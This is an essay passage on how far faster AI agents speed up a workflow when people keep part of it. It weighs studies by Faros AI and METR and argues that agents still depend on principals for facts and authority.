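When people keep half the work, agents that are ten times as fast make the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and agents that are 100 times as fast make it only 2.0 times as fast. Cutting the human share to a quarter would make the process 3.1 times as fast, even with the slower agents. Faros AI's study of development teams fits this pattern, because teams that merged far more code did not release measurably more often.

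METR's findings conflict with this less than they may seem to. Anthropic's staff build the models they use, can redesign their own work, and have a lot of computing power. A hospital that wanted to delegate as much to agents would have to change its liability rules, its records and the jobs of people who never chose to work with them.

Defenders of the capability view reply that *h* isn't fixed. People keep some steps because the law or their own caution requires it, but they keep many others because agents do them badly. METR's judgment tasks and the complaints of OpenAI's researchers suggest that agents do badly at steps calling for research judgment. Knowing when to ask, what to check and which results look suspicious are abilities too. A model that had them could write its own brief, choose its own tests and supervise other agents, and much of what now counts as management would become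 part of the model. Developers already make the model and the harness harder to separate by training models inside particular harnesses. In a study that Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on one harness's runs lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

Even a more capable agent would lack facts that nobody has told it and authority that its principal hasn't given it. If company policy doesn't specify which day's exchange rate to use, even a perfect agent would have to ask, and that part of the job would wait for the answer.
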